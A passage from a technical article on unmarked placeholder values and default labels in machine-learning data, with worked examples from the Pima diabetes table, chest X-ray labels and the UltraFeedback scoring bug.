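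Zhou and colleagues also tested a yes/no version of this example, in which a 0 can be a real value. On a scale where guessing the mean scores 1 and lower is better, the old linear model scored 1.26, while XGBoost scored 0.17 whether they trained it on old or new records. XGBoost did well partly because the design is symmetrical. A "yes" disappears from both columns with probability 0.9 · 0.1 in either period, so a pair of zeros means the same thing in both. In a second artificial table, where the two columns had different effects, XGBoost scored 0.48 with the old records and 0.20 with the new ones.

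### Worse than guessing the mean

An outdated model can also do much worse than guessing. Suppose *y* = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise and x₂ = −3x₁ + *u*, where x₁, *u* and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. The effects of x₁ cancel out, so *y* equals *u* plus noise and has variance 2. A model trained on complete records learns the correct weights, 3 and 1.

Then the clinic stops collecting x₁, and the export writes 0 in its place. The model's prediction is now just x₂, which still contains −3x₁ with nothing to cancel it. Its mean squared error is 10, compared with 2 for always guessing the mean. If each 3 in the example were a 10, the model's error would be 101, and guessing the mean would still give 2. The model's error grows without limit as that number increases.

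Adding an indicator after training wouldn't help, because every training row included x₁. Developers can prepare a model for missing values by hiding values at random during training. *Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this and replaces the hidden values with codes outside the normal range. *MIRRAMS* (2025) also uses extra masking to prepare models for unfamiliar gaps.

These examples are severe and may not be typical. Zhou and colleagues also took the features of three public tables, generated artificial outcomes, and zeroed values at random. Each column had its own missing rate in the old records, for training, and in the new records, for use, with rates from 0 to 90%. Training XGBoost on the old records instead of the new ones increased its error noticeably but not drastically, from 0.35 to 0.38 on the Adult census table and from 0.27 to 0.35 on a thyroid table, where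 the gap was largest.

### Correcting for the change

A single table doesn't show how many of its zeros are false. If half the people in a column are a "yes" and half of those answers are missing and stored as zeros, the column looks the same as a complete one with 25% "yes". But if the population hasn't changed between two periods and the share of recorded "yes" answers doubles, then twice as many of the true ones are being recorded. Zhou and colleagues proved that such ratios between periods are enough to work out the best linear model for the new records, without knowing the new outcomes or the actual missing rates.

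Their printed formula multiplies by *r*, the relative missingness rate, but the correct factor seems to be 1 − *r*. If nothing changes between the two periods, *r* is 0, so the printed formula would set every weight to 0.

Zhou and colleagues' two corrections did not help on real intensive-care records from two hospitals. A model trained at the second hospital to predict deaths within 48 hours had an AUC of 0.59 at the first, where a locally trained model reached 0.71. The corrections lowered the 0.59 to 0.54 and 0.56. The hospitals probably differ in their patients as well as their record-keeping, and doctors don't skip measurements at random. The theorems therefore don't apply to this comparison, which doesn't show how much of the drop came from missing values.

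### Gaps that carry information

An indicator is less reliable when staff decide what to record by looking at the patient. The pneumonia model described earlier was trained without any recorded normal pulses. If the hospital installs monitors that record everyone's pulse, the model will overestimate the risk for most patients, even with an indicator. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) uses a similar change as a realistic test. During training, which values are missing depends on the data, and afterward collection is automated.

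Developers therefore have to decide whether a model should use the pattern of gaps. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes the trade-off. A model that uses the pattern has more information and can be more accurate while the pattern lasts. A model that correctly ignores the pattern loses this advantage, but its predictions aren't distorted when the pattern changes. Using the pattern is especially risky when the training table includes measurements that won't be available in use.

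### Deciding whether to leave a code in place

A placeholder code can stay unchanged only if every condition in the middle column of this table is true. If nobody knows whether the records will change, it is safer to assume they will.

| What to check | Leave the code if | Don't leave it if |
|---|---|---|
| Real values | No real entry can equal the code, as with a blood pressure of 0 | Real entries can equal it, as with 0 earlier hospital stays, "no" for vaccination or a 1 January birthday |
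| Meaning | The code has one meaning | It covers several situations, such as "never happened" and "no record" |
| Model | The model uses decision trees, or treats the code as a separate category | The model is a linear regression, compares rows by distance, or is a neural network that receives the code as an ordinary number |
| Amount of data | Many rows have the code, and the recorded values cover the whole normal range | The code is rare, or staff recorded only abnormal values |
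| Software | The system in use writes the same code | It writes a blank, a different code or a newly calculated average |
| Record-keeping | The same kinds of values will go missing, for the same reasons and about as often | A new form, site, device or policy will change what people record |
| Role of the column | The column is a feature | The column is the label, which the theorems assume is correct |

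## How to find unmarked placeholders in a table

A search for unmarked placeholders should begin with simple checks on every column. Algorithms are mainly useful for placeholders that fall inside the normal range. These steps can only identify suspected placeholders, which someone then has to check in the documentation or with the people who supplied the data.

| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
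| List each column's most frequent values | Codes and defaults that many rows share | Rare placeholders |
| Count the rows at the lowest and highest values | -999, 9999, or a 0 among weights | Anything inside the normal range |
| Search for repeated digits and odd formats | 5555555555, or a question mark among dates | Fake values in the right format |
| Compare the values with what is possible | A blood pressure of 0 | False values that could be true |
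| Compare each value's count with its neighbors' counts | A default inside the normal range, such as 1 January | Placeholders too few to stand out |
| Test whether the rows with a given value resemble a random sample of the table | Defaults that fall on all kinds of rows | Defaults that fall mostly on one kind of row |
| Fit a model and look for jumps in its predictions | Filled-in values whose rows have unusual outcomes | Filled-in values whose rows have ordinary outcomes |

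The diastolic blood pressure column of the Pima diabetes table is good for practice because 35 of its 768 values are placeholder zeros.

### Simple checks

The ten most frequent values in the blood pressure column are 70 (57 women), 74 (52), 68 and 78 (45 each), 72 (44), 64 (43), 80 (40), 76 (39), 60 (37) and 0 (35). The 0 ranks tenth, so a list of the top five would miss it.

The lowest values in the column are 0 (35 women), 24 (1), 30 (2) and 38 (1). Real measurements usually become rarer toward the end of their range, but here 0 is more common than the next eight values combined. The readings of 24 and 30 are also hard to believe, but they occur only once or twice, so they are more likely to be typing errors than placeholder codes.

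A gap in the middle of a column's range of values is as suspicious as a cluster at the end. A histogram would have revealed such a gap in the pneumonia data, where no patient had a recorded heart rate in the normal range.

One way to find placeholders in text columns and identification numbers is to search for strings that people type to get past a form, such as one key pressed ten times or a run of consecutive digits. This only makes sense for long strings, because short values such as a blood pressure of 66 or 88 can repeat a digit and still be ordinary readings.

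Deciding which values are possible takes knowledge of the subject. *Data Smells* (Foidl, Felderer and Ramler, 2022), a catalog of 36 suspicious patterns in data, gives the example of 999, which is probably an emergency number in a phone directory but probably means that the age is missing in an age column.

True zeros are the most common source of false alarms. *Wrangling Data Issues to be Wrangled* (2024) gives the example of a final price of 0.0, which is valid because a product can be free, but suspicious if half of the products are. It helps to check whether the number of zeros fits the pattern of counts for the other values. The Pima table lists 111 women with no pregnancies, 135 with one, 103 with two and 75 with three, so the number of zeros is plausible. Some of the 111 could still be unknowns, but nothing in the counts suggests it.

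### Spikes and rounded numbers

A default inside the normal range often appears as a spike, a value that is much more common than the values around it. To judge a spike, let *c* be the value's count and *m* the average count of its two neighbors. In a smooth column, the difference between *c* and *m* varies by about √(1.5*m*) through chance alone, so a useful score is

z = (*c* − *m*) / √(1.5*m*).

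A score above 3 is rare without a cause.

Rounding complicates this. Of the 733 real blood pressures in the Pima table, 708 are even numbers, probably because the staff read them from a gauge with a mark every 2 mmHg. Nobody has a reading of 69 or 71, so the 57 readings of 70 look like a large spike next to those values. Comparing 70 with 68 and 72 instead, which appear 44.5 times on average, gives it a score of 1.5. None of the other common readings scores above 2.

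People also favor round numbers when they estimate something, such as their weight or income. Rounding can make all the multiples of ten more common, for example, while a default makes only one value more common. If 70 looks too common, comparing it with 60 and 80 as well can help distinguish a default from rounding. In the blood pressure column, 24% of the real readings end in 0, compared with the 20% expected if all even digits were equally common, and this mild excess is spread over all the tens.

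Decimals can also reveal a placeholder. The mean of the real blood pressures is 72.405. If somebody had filled the gaps with that mean, it would be the only value in the column that isn't a whole number.

### Automating the simple checks

*The Data Linter* (Hynes and Sculley, 2017) describes a Google program that inspects a dataset before training, lists possible problems and suggests changes suited to the type of model. The program is named after linters, which scan code for likely mistakes. Foidl and colleagues counted 13 checks in it and found that it can detect six of their 36 patterns.

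An open-source linter's *Full lint catalog & Configuration guide* includes several checks that can expose placeholders. One flags numerical columns in which very few values differ in sign from the rest, which would catch a -999 among weights. Another uses Tukey's fences, a standard outlier rule. It takes the range that holds the middle half of the values, extends it on both sides by a multiple of its width (usually 1.5), and flags any value outside the extended range.

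In the blood pressure column, the middle half of the values runs from 62 to 80, so the fences are at 35 and 107. The rule flags 45 rows, including all 35 zeros. In the insulin column, it misses every zero. Nearly half of the values there are 0, so the middle half starts at 0 and the rule treats 0 as normal. The same thing happens with skin thickness. This kind of outlier rule stops working when a placeholder fills more than a quarter of a column, which is when the placeholder does the most damage. The list of frequent values catches these placeholders, because any value that common will be at or near the top.

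### Rows that resemble a random sample

To find defaults inside the normal range, Hua and Pei assume that real values are correlated with other values in the same row. Customers who are really retired, for example, are mostly over 60. If a form records "retired" for everybody who skips the question, some 25-year-olds will be listed as retired too. So when a value often serves as a default, the rows that hold it should include a large group that resembles the whole table.

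Hua and Pei measure the resemblance with pairs of values from different columns. For two values *a* and *b*, the correlation, also called the lift, is

Corr(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*)),

where P is a share of all rows. If 20% of customers live in the north, 10% pay by invoice and 4% do both, the lift is 0.04 / (0.2 · 0.1) = 2. Customers in the north are twice as likely to pay by invoice as customers in general.

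A group of rows *U* then gets the quality score

φ(*U*) = Σ P(*a*, *b*) / (1 + |Corr(*a*, *b*) − Corr_U(*a*, *b*)|^q).

The sum covers every pair that occurs in *U*. P and Corr are calculated from the whole table, and Corr_U is the lift within *U*. A pair adds more to the sum if it is common or if its lift in *U* is close to its lift in the whole table. With *q* = 1, the setting Hua and Pei normally use, the pair "north" and "invoice" adds 0.04 if its lift in *U* is also 2, but only 0.01 if its lift there is 5.

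If *N* rows hold a value, the value's final score is the highest (|*U*| / *N*) · φ(*U*) among all groups *U* of those rows. Trying every group is impractical, since even 35 rows form about 34 billion groups. The program instead starts with all *N* rows, removes the row whose removal raises the score most, and repeats this until no removal helps. A faster but rougher version chooses rows by checking whether removing each one brings the lifts closer to those of the whole table.

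Hua and Pei tested the method on the Pima table and reported the most suspicious value in each column:

| Column | Suspect | Rows | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 0 | 111 | Real value |
| Glucose | 91 | 9 | Real value; the method missed the five zeros |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0 | 35 | Placeholder |
| Skin thickness | 0 | 227 | Placeholder |
| Insulin | 0 | 374 | Placeholder |
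| BMI | 0 | 11 | Placeholder |
| Diabetes pedigree | None | | Every value is too rare to test |
| Age | 21 | 63 | Real value |

The method used no medical knowledge, so four correct answers out of seven is a decent result. Hua and Pei also count 21 as a probable default for age. A simpler explanation is that the study included only women aged 21 or over, many of them young. Age 22 is even more common, with 72 women.

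The result for blood pressure is less certain because the two searches disagree. The faster one picks 0, but the slower one, which calculates the score exactly at each step, picks 70, the most common reading. The 35 women with a 0 for blood pressure also aren't a random sample of the table. At least 33 of them have a 0 for insulin too, compared with 49% of all the women.

The second real test used reports of harmful drug effects that the US Food and Drug Administration received in early 2004. Hua and Pei kept the seven most complete columns and the 18,174 reports with no gaps in those columns. For the date of the event, the method picked 1 January 2003, a plausible stand-in for "some time in 2003". It picked 19 March 2004 for the date the agency received the report and 11 March 2004 for the date the sender wrote it. Those two dates could be defaults or days on which somebody processed a large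 batch.

Hua and Pei acknowledge this weakness, using tax returns as an example. All kinds of people file on the last day, so the rows with that date resemble the whole table even though the date is real. To avoid such cases, Hua and Pei first check whether most of a column's frequent values have rows that look like random samples. If so, the method can't tell a default from any other value, and they skip the column. By that test, the method should also skip a column of birthdays without the year, since people born on 12 May are as mixed a group as people with a false 1 January. Counting works better there because the expected number for each date is known.

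### Finding the value is easier than finding the rows

Hua and Pei also inserted placeholders into a table of 699 breast tumors. One column rates the evenness of cell size from 1 to 10, and they replaced randomly chosen ratings with 0. The method ranked 0 first among suspected placeholders only when it filled more than 6% of the column, or about 42 rows, whereas a check for values outside the 1-to-10 range would have found even a single 0.

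They then used 6, a valid rating, as the placeholder. The method ranked it first once they had replaced 8% of the ratings. At that point 82 rows held a 6, and 56 of those were placeholders. The method flagged 75 of the 82 rows as suspicious, including 55 of the 56 placeholders.

The selection includes nearly every false entry, which Hua and Pei count as a success, but it also includes 20 of the 26 real ones. False entries made up 73% of the selected rows, compared with 68% of all rows with a 6. So the method identified the placeholder value but was barely better than chance at picking out the false rows. The conditions were also favorable, since the planted values fell completely at random.

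### FAHES

Qahtan and colleagues combined three detectors in FAHES. The program reports a value if any one of them flags it.

The format detector replaces each character with its type, so "Male" becomes one capital and three lowercase letters. It merges similar patterns until only a few are left, then flags those that cover less than 1% of the column's distinct values. In a column of full dates, this catches a question mark or a bare "2008". It also scores repetition. If a string *S* contains *t* copies of a shorter string *s*, and the longest string in the column has *M* characters, the score is

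rep(*S*) = (|*s*| · *t* / |*S*|) · (|*s*| · *t* / *M*),

where the vertical bars mean length. In a column of ten-digit phone numbers, 5555555555 scores 1 and 555 scores 0.3. The second factor keeps the score low for short strings, which often repeat a character for ordinary reasons.

The outlier detector places a small bell curve on every entry in the column and adds up the curves to estimate how densely the numbers lie around each value. A frequent placeholder creates its own peak, so it no longer looks like an outlier. FAHES therefore removes all copies of a value before measuring the density there. In the Pima column, the 35 zeros produce a peak about a tenth as high as the main one. Without them, the nearest reading is 24, and the density at 0 drops to almost nothing. The detector tests only frequent values, so it ignores the single reading of 24.

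FAHES's detector for plausible values builds on Hua and Pei's idea. For each value, it compares all the rows containing that value with the whole table, rather than searching for the best group among them, and it tries several combinations of columns. FAHES is much faster as a result, taking 0.04 seconds on the Pima table compared with 213 seconds for Hua and Pei's program.

Qahtan and colleagues evaluated FAHES on 32 tables from five sources, in which they had marked the placeholders by hand. Recall is the share of placeholders that a method finds, and precision is the share of its suggestions that are correct. Across the five sources, FAHES had a recall of 73% to 98% and a precision of 37% to 52%. The published percentages fit a total of 183 placeholder values, counting each value once however many rows hold it. That gives these approximate totals:

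| Method | Placeholders found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAHES, all detectors | 155 | 85% | 45% |
| Format detector alone | 131 | 72% | 60% |
| Outlier detector alone | 17 | 9% | 71% |
| Plausible-value detector alone | 81 | 44% | 45% |
| Hua and Pei's program | 75 | 41% | 18% |
| dBoost, a general outlier detector | 54 | 30% | Under 1% |

FAHES made about 11 suggestions per table, of which five were correct. A person can check 11 values in a few minutes, so the correct ones are worth the time. dBoost made more than 10,000 suggestions in total, too many for anyone to check.

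Most of the success came from placeholders with odd formats, which are the easiest to see. The evaluation doesn't show how many plausible-looking placeholders FAHES caught, because the 183 include all kinds.

The hand-made answers are also questionable. In the Adult census table, "Some College" is the normal category for people who attended college without getting a degree, and it covers more than a fifth of the table, but Qahtan and colleagues count it as a placeholder for education. A capital gain of 99999 in the same table is probably a cap on very large gains, but they describe it as a missing value. Experts can disagree about such values, so the precision figures are only rough.

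### Jumps in a fitted model

A model can expose a placeholder because people who were given it often have different outcomes from people with similar real values. Chen and colleagues use this in two ways, both with the kind of model described earlier, which gives each value of a feature its own contribution to the predicted risk.

The test of whether a known code is informative also works for a suspected code. It divides the code's contribution by its standard error, and a ratio above about 2 or below about -2 suggests that the gaps aren't random.

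In the Pima column, 16 of the 35 women with a blood pressure of 0 have diabetes (46%), compared with 252 of the other 733 (34%). Ignoring the other columns, the difference in log odds is 0.47 with a standard error of 0.35. That is only 1.4 standard errors, so the test doesn't detect a link. With only 35 rows, the odds would have to roughly double for the test to detect one. The missing values are still far from random, as the matching zeros for insulin show. The test only detects a link with the outcome, so a value can be a placeholder even when the test finds no link.

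Separate codes can also show that values are missing for different reasons. In American records of births and infant deaths from 2013, one code for the father's education means the parents declined to answer. Another marks the 10% of records from areas that still used an older birth certificate without the question. Chen and colleagues found that the risk of infant death was slightly above average where parents had declined to answer and slightly below average under the old certificate. They had expected an average risk under the old certificate, since the form didn't depend on the father, but the areas that used it evidently differed from the rest of the country.

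Chen and colleagues' other method looks for gaps that somebody has filled with a column's mean or median. Such a value can create a sudden dip or peak in the risk curve, as with the lung measurements at 323.6. The method divides the curve into bins and calculates the second difference for each one, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. For bins of equal width, it is proportional to

f(k + 1) − 2f(k) + f(k − 1),

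where f(k) is the contribution of bin *k*. Where a curve falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.29 to 0.28, the result is 0. Where it goes from 0.30 to −0.20 and back to 0.28, the result is 0.98.

An outlier detector then picks out the most extreme 5% of bins across all features. It does this even in perfect data, so most of these bins don't indicate a problem. Chen and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only if one of them contains the column's mean or median. They can find this bin without knowing which values are false, because filling gaps with the mean doesn't change the mean, and the same is true of the median.

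The researchers tried this method on 13 columns of intensive-care data after filling the gaps with the mean. It flagged four columns, including heart rate, where they had not noticed the spike by eye. It flagged none of the columns that had been complete from the start.

The method finds only some kinds of placeholders. It would miss a default blood pressure of 120 unless that was the mean or median. It also leaves out the first and last bins of each curve, so it wouldn't find the Pima zeros. If software fills each gap with a separate estimate, the false values spread over a wide range and leave no single spike. When Chen and colleagues filled the lung measurements this way, the estimates affected patients with values anywhere from 0 to 800.

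### Checking whether the suspects follow a pattern

Once an analyst has a list of suspicious entries, the next thing to find out is whether they depend on other data. If nearly all of the zeros come from one clinic, they probably reflect how that clinic keeps its records. Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *MechDetect*, test for such patterns by training a model to predict which entries of a column are wrong. They do this three times:

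- with all columns, including the correct values of the column in question;
- with all columns, but after shuffling the list of errors so that any pattern disappears;
- with all columns except the one in question.

If the model does no better with the real list than with the shuffled one, the errors are probably completely random. If it does better with the real list but gets worse when the column itself is left out, the errors probably depend on the column's own values. If leaving out the column makes no difference, the errors depend on the other columns, or those columns contain the same information.

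Jung and colleagues tested the procedure by deleting values from 101 complete datasets in known ways. It identified the right mechanism 89% of the time when it had the original values, which nobody has for a real placeholder. When they ran it on the tables with the values deleted, it almost never classified random gaps as random. The gaps were visible in the column itself, so the model could predict them perfectly, and the procedure treated that as evidence of a pattern.

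Someone with only the recorded table can still remove the column and compare the result with a shuffled copy. In the Pima table, this would show that zeros in blood pressure go with zeros in insulin and skin thickness. It wouldn't show whether the blood pressure zeros also depend on the true blood pressure, because the table doesn't contain it.

### Detectors that use language models

Recent work tries to replace hand-written rules with a language model's general knowledge, which may well include the fact that a blood pressure can't be 0. *ZeroED* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write small checking programs for each column and label a sample of entries as right or wrong. The sample contains a typical entry from each group of similar entries. After some cross-checking, the method applies each label to the rest of its group and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels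 to check the whole table.

In tests on seven datasets, this method improved on earlier ones by up to 30% in F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The figure covers typos, broken rules and other errors as well as missing values, so it is weak evidence of how well the method finds placeholders in particular.

Having the model summarize each column first is sensible, because most of the evidence in this section is visible only when many values are viewed together. AI agents that clean tables on their own tend to neglect this, according to *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025).

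### What the table alone can't reveal

Bhadauria and colleagues warn about rare placeholders that fit the column's distribution. For example, in a table of 10,000 patients, about 27 should have a birthday on 1 January, typically give or take 5. If another 10 records contain that date as a placeholder, the total will be about 37, which is unusual but not extraordinary. An analyst who checks every day of the year is even less likely to notice, because the most common birthday in such a table will have about 44 patients by chance alone.

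Placeholders are easier to detect in larger tables. With a million patients, the expected number born on each day of the year is about 2,740, give or take 52, so 160 placeholders on one day would stand out. That is 0.016% of the table, compared with about 0.16% for the smaller table. But real differences between days also become visible, such as fewer scheduled births on holidays.

The blood pressure column can show the same limit. Suppose somebody had replaced the 35 zeros with the median of the real readings, 72, before sharing the file. The count for 72 would rise from 44 to 79, against an average of 54.5 for its neighbors, and its spike score would be 2.7. A careful analyst would probably look into it. If there had been only 15 zeros to replace, the count would be 59 and the score 0.5, and no check on this column alone would give reason for suspicion.

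Comparing a column with others sometimes reveals placeholders that counts miss, but only if the placeholders are in rows where they look out of place. Qahtan and colleagues consider plausible placeholders hard or impossible to detect when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. They say the same of fake values that vary at random, such as the ages that children make up to open an account on a site with a minimum age. The children pick different numbers, so there is no repeated value to find. Only evidence from outside the table, such as the original forms or a second source for the same people, can show that these entries are false.

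## Default labels and wrong labels

A placeholder in the label column gives the model a wrong answer to learn from, while a placeholder in a feature column affects only one of many inputs. Some wrong labels are defaults that nobody chose, and these are usually harder to find than ordinary labeling mistakes.

### Labels that nobody assigned

Large chest X-ray collections take their labels from radiologists' written reports, because paying doctors to read hundreds of thousands of images again would cost too much. A program searches each report for about 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. In CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from Stanford, a finding is labeled 1 if the radiologist reported it, 0 if they ruled it out, -1 if they were unsure, and left blank if they didn't mention it. Many training programs fill the blanks with 0, which turns "not mentioned" into "absent".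 ChestX-ray14, an older collection from the US National Institutes of Health, doesn't separate findings that were ruled out from those that weren't mentioned. It lists only the findings that the program extracted for each image, and users treat all the others as absent.

When a radiology report doesn't mention a condition, labeling it absent is usually right, since a radiologist who sees a collapsed lung will write it down. But radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the scan. They may leave out something that doctor already knows, or write "no change since Tuesday", which a search for "pneumonia" won't match.

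Object detection has a similar default. A detector learns from photos in which people have drawn boxes around objects, and training normally treats any region without a box as background. If an annotator boxes 15 of the 20 sheep in a field, training penalizes the detector for finding the other five. If the test photos have the same gaps, correct detections are counted as errors there too. Google's Open Images collection avoids part of this problem by recording which kinds of object somebody checked for in each photo, so that scoring can ignore detections of any other kind.

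Programs that extract labels from text can also create defaults. Suppose a developer asks a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10 and uses a script to extract the number from each reply. Some replies won't contain a number. If the script records a 5 for those replies, they will look the same as the 5s the model gave.

### What missing positives do to the predictions

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, but the radiologists mention it in only 600 of those reports. The other 400 images get the label 0. If the omissions are random, a model that fits the labels perfectly predicts

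*c* · *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of pneumonia for image *x*, and *c* is the share of positives recorded as positive, here 0.6. A patient with a true probability of 80% gets a prediction of 48%. If the hospital uses a cut-off of 50%, the model clears this patient, and it will flag only patients whose true probability is above 83%.

The order of the patients stays the same, so the model can still help decide which scans to read first, but anyone who relies on the predicted probabilities will underestimate the risk.

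The test set hides the error because it is also missing 40% of its positive labels. Among test images with a prediction of 48%, about 48% have a recorded 1, so the model looks well calibrated. On all 10,000 images, a flawless detector would flag the 1,000 real cases, but only 600 of those have a positive label, so its measured precision would be 60% instead of 100%.

Dividing each prediction by *c* corrects the error, but estimating *c* requires doctors to reread a random sample of the images. A sample of 500 would contain about 50 real cases, enough to estimate *c* to within about 14 percentage points.

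This correction works only if the omissions are random. Suppose 30% of patients with a first scan have pneumonia, and radiologists mention it in 90% of those cases. Among patients with a follow-up scan, 60% have it, but radiologists mention it in only 30% of those cases because the referring doctor already knows. The recorded rates are 27% for first scans and 18% for follow-ups. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of scan, perhaps by the tubes and wires visible in a follow-up, will rank follow-up patients as less likely to have pneumonia, although they are twice as likely to have it.

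### The scoring bug in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset for teaching chatbots which answers people would prefer. It contains 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions, about four for each. The language model GPT-4 gave each answer a written critique and an overall score, plus separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Developers use these numbers to pair a "chosen" answer with a "rejected" answer to the same instruction. That choice is the label, and they train a model to favor the chosen answer.

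In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the chosen answers by score and read the ones at the top. Many were useless and had harsh critiques. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) reported that a bug had turned the lowest scores, 1 or less, into high ones such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. The critique of one answer with a score of 10 was that the chatbot had produced no output.

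The bug report doesn't give the cause, but the false scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.75 multiplied by ten. A script may have assumed that any score of 1 or less was a fraction of the maximum and rescaled it. That would be correct for an answer graded 0.8 out of 1, but it would turn 1 out of 10, the worst possible grade, into 10, the best.

One of the staff counted the affected rows by running a sentiment classifier on the critiques. About 1,800 rows had a score of 10 and a critique that the classifier rated negative. Argilla later put the number of problem examples at about 2,000, or 3% of the instructions. Both counts are rough because the classifier made mistakes. For example, it rated the critique of the empty answer as positive with 99% confidence.

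The errors were concentrated among the top scores. The highest-scoring group that the staff examined had only 9,964 rows, so the 1,800 suspect rows made up about 18% of it. Higher scores went with more positive critiques across nearly all rows (a correlation of 0.35), but with less positive critiques in the top group (-0.60).

Hugging Face had used these overall scores to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a popular open chatbot. Argilla names Tülu as another model trained on UltraFeedback, but doesn't specify which scores its developers used. For its own chatbot, Notus, Argilla repeated Zephyr's training with the average of the four separate ratings in place of the overall score. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the preference data was the only difference between the two:

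| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (share of comparisons won) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |

These differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a gap of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the bug's effect, because the new scores changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs, far more than the 3% that had the error. Nobody seems to have retrained Zephyr with only the false scores corrected. Zephyr still did well for its size, so the bug can't have ruined it.

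*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes UltraFeedback as a widely used open preference dataset. Anyone who works from an old copy should look for answers that have both a score of 10 and a scathing critique.

### Why random errors do less harm than defaults

Zephyr's good results are consistent with much earlier research in which models performed well despite many wrong labels. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. The network still got more than 90% of the test digits right. Random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, so for every 101 images of a 7, about 11 are labeled 7 and about 10 have each of the other labels. The correct label is still the most common, and with enough images a network can detect the difference.

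With two classes, the effect of random errors is easy to calculate. If a share *e* of all labels is swapped at random, a model that fits the recorded labels predicts

*e* + (1 − 2*e*) · *p*(*x*).

This moves every prediction toward 50% but never past it, as long as *e* is below one half. Compare that with recording 40% of the positives as negative:

| True probability | Prediction if 20% of all labels are swapped | Prediction if 40% of positives become negative |
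|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 56% | 36% |
| 80% | 68% | 48% |

In both cases 80% is too low, but with random swaps the patient is still on the correct side of a 50% cut-off. Random errors mostly increase the amount of data needed. With 20% of labels swapped, differences between patients shrink to 60% of their true size, so a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples to measure them equally well.

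Default labels are worse than random label errors because their errors all go in the same direction and often fall on a recognizable group, such as follow-up scans. More data won't help, because the model will only learn more precisely which patients get the default. An extreme case is the Kaggle heart disease file in which every diagnosis appears to be reversed. Its labels are perfectly consistent, so the reversal doesn't affect the test score.

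The UltraFeedback errors also all moved scores from the bottom of the scale to the top. A model trained on enough such pairs could learn that saying nothing is better than giving a mediocre answer. But the faulty pairs were a small minority, and most of the others would have taught the opposite.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. It works with any classifier that gives probabilities. The prediction for each row has to come from a model that didn't train on that row, because a model can memorize a wrong label and repeat it. The usual solution is cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four.

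Here are ten invented X-rays with their recorded labels and predictions:

| Image | Recorded label | Predicted probability of pneumonia | Predicted probability of no pneumonia | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.10 | Pneumonia |
| B | Pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.20 | Pneumonia |
| C | Pneumonia | 0.70 | 0.30 | Pneumonia |
| D | Pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.80 | No pneumonia |
| E | No pneumonia | 0.05 | 0.95 | No pneumonia |
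| F | No pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.90 | No pneumonia |
| G | No pneumonia | 0.15 | 0.85 | No pneumonia |
| H | No pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.80 | No pneumonia |
| I | No pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |
| J | No pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.22 | Pneumonia |

1. Calculate a threshold for each class. This is the average probability that the model gives the class among the rows with that label. For pneumonia it is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.65, and for no pneumonia it is 0.72.
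2. Count each row under the class whose threshold it reaches. A row that reaches both goes to the more probable class, and a row that reaches neither, like image I, is left out. The result is a count matrix:

| Recorded label | Counted as pneumonia | Counted as no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 3 | 1 |
| No pneumonia | 1 | 4 |

3. Scale each line of the matrix to the number of rows with that label. Six images have the label "no pneumonia" but the matrix counts only five, so the 1 and 4 become 1.2 and 4.8. Dividing everything by ten gives the estimated share of each combination: 0.30 and 0.10 in the first line, 0.12 and 0.48 in the second.
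4. Estimate the share of wrong labels, which is 1 − (0.30 + 0.48) = 0.22. In ten images, that is about two errors.
5. Flag that many rows, starting with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other. D has a margin of -0.60 and J has -0.56, so these two are the suspects. The next lowest is I, with 0.20.

The separate thresholds help when positive labels are missing. If 40% of the positives are recorded as negative at random, every predicted probability of pneumonia is 0.6 times what it should be. The threshold for pneumonia falls by the same factor, so the same images reach it, whereas a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would miss most of them.

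Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on anything else about the row. This is reasonable for many human mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives the example of a tiger, which people are more likely to mislabel as a cheetah than as a CD player. Defaults often break the assumption. If every follow-up scan gets the label "no pneumonia", a model trained on four fifths of the data learns this pattern and predicts the same label for follow-up scans in the remaining fifth. The predictions then agree with the wrong labels, so confident learning doesn't flag them.

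### Label errors in ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to search ten popular test sets for wrong labels. They showed the flagged examples, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets, to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Five workers judged whether each example matched the recorded label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

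| Test set | Contents | Suspects checked | Confirmed | Errors in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
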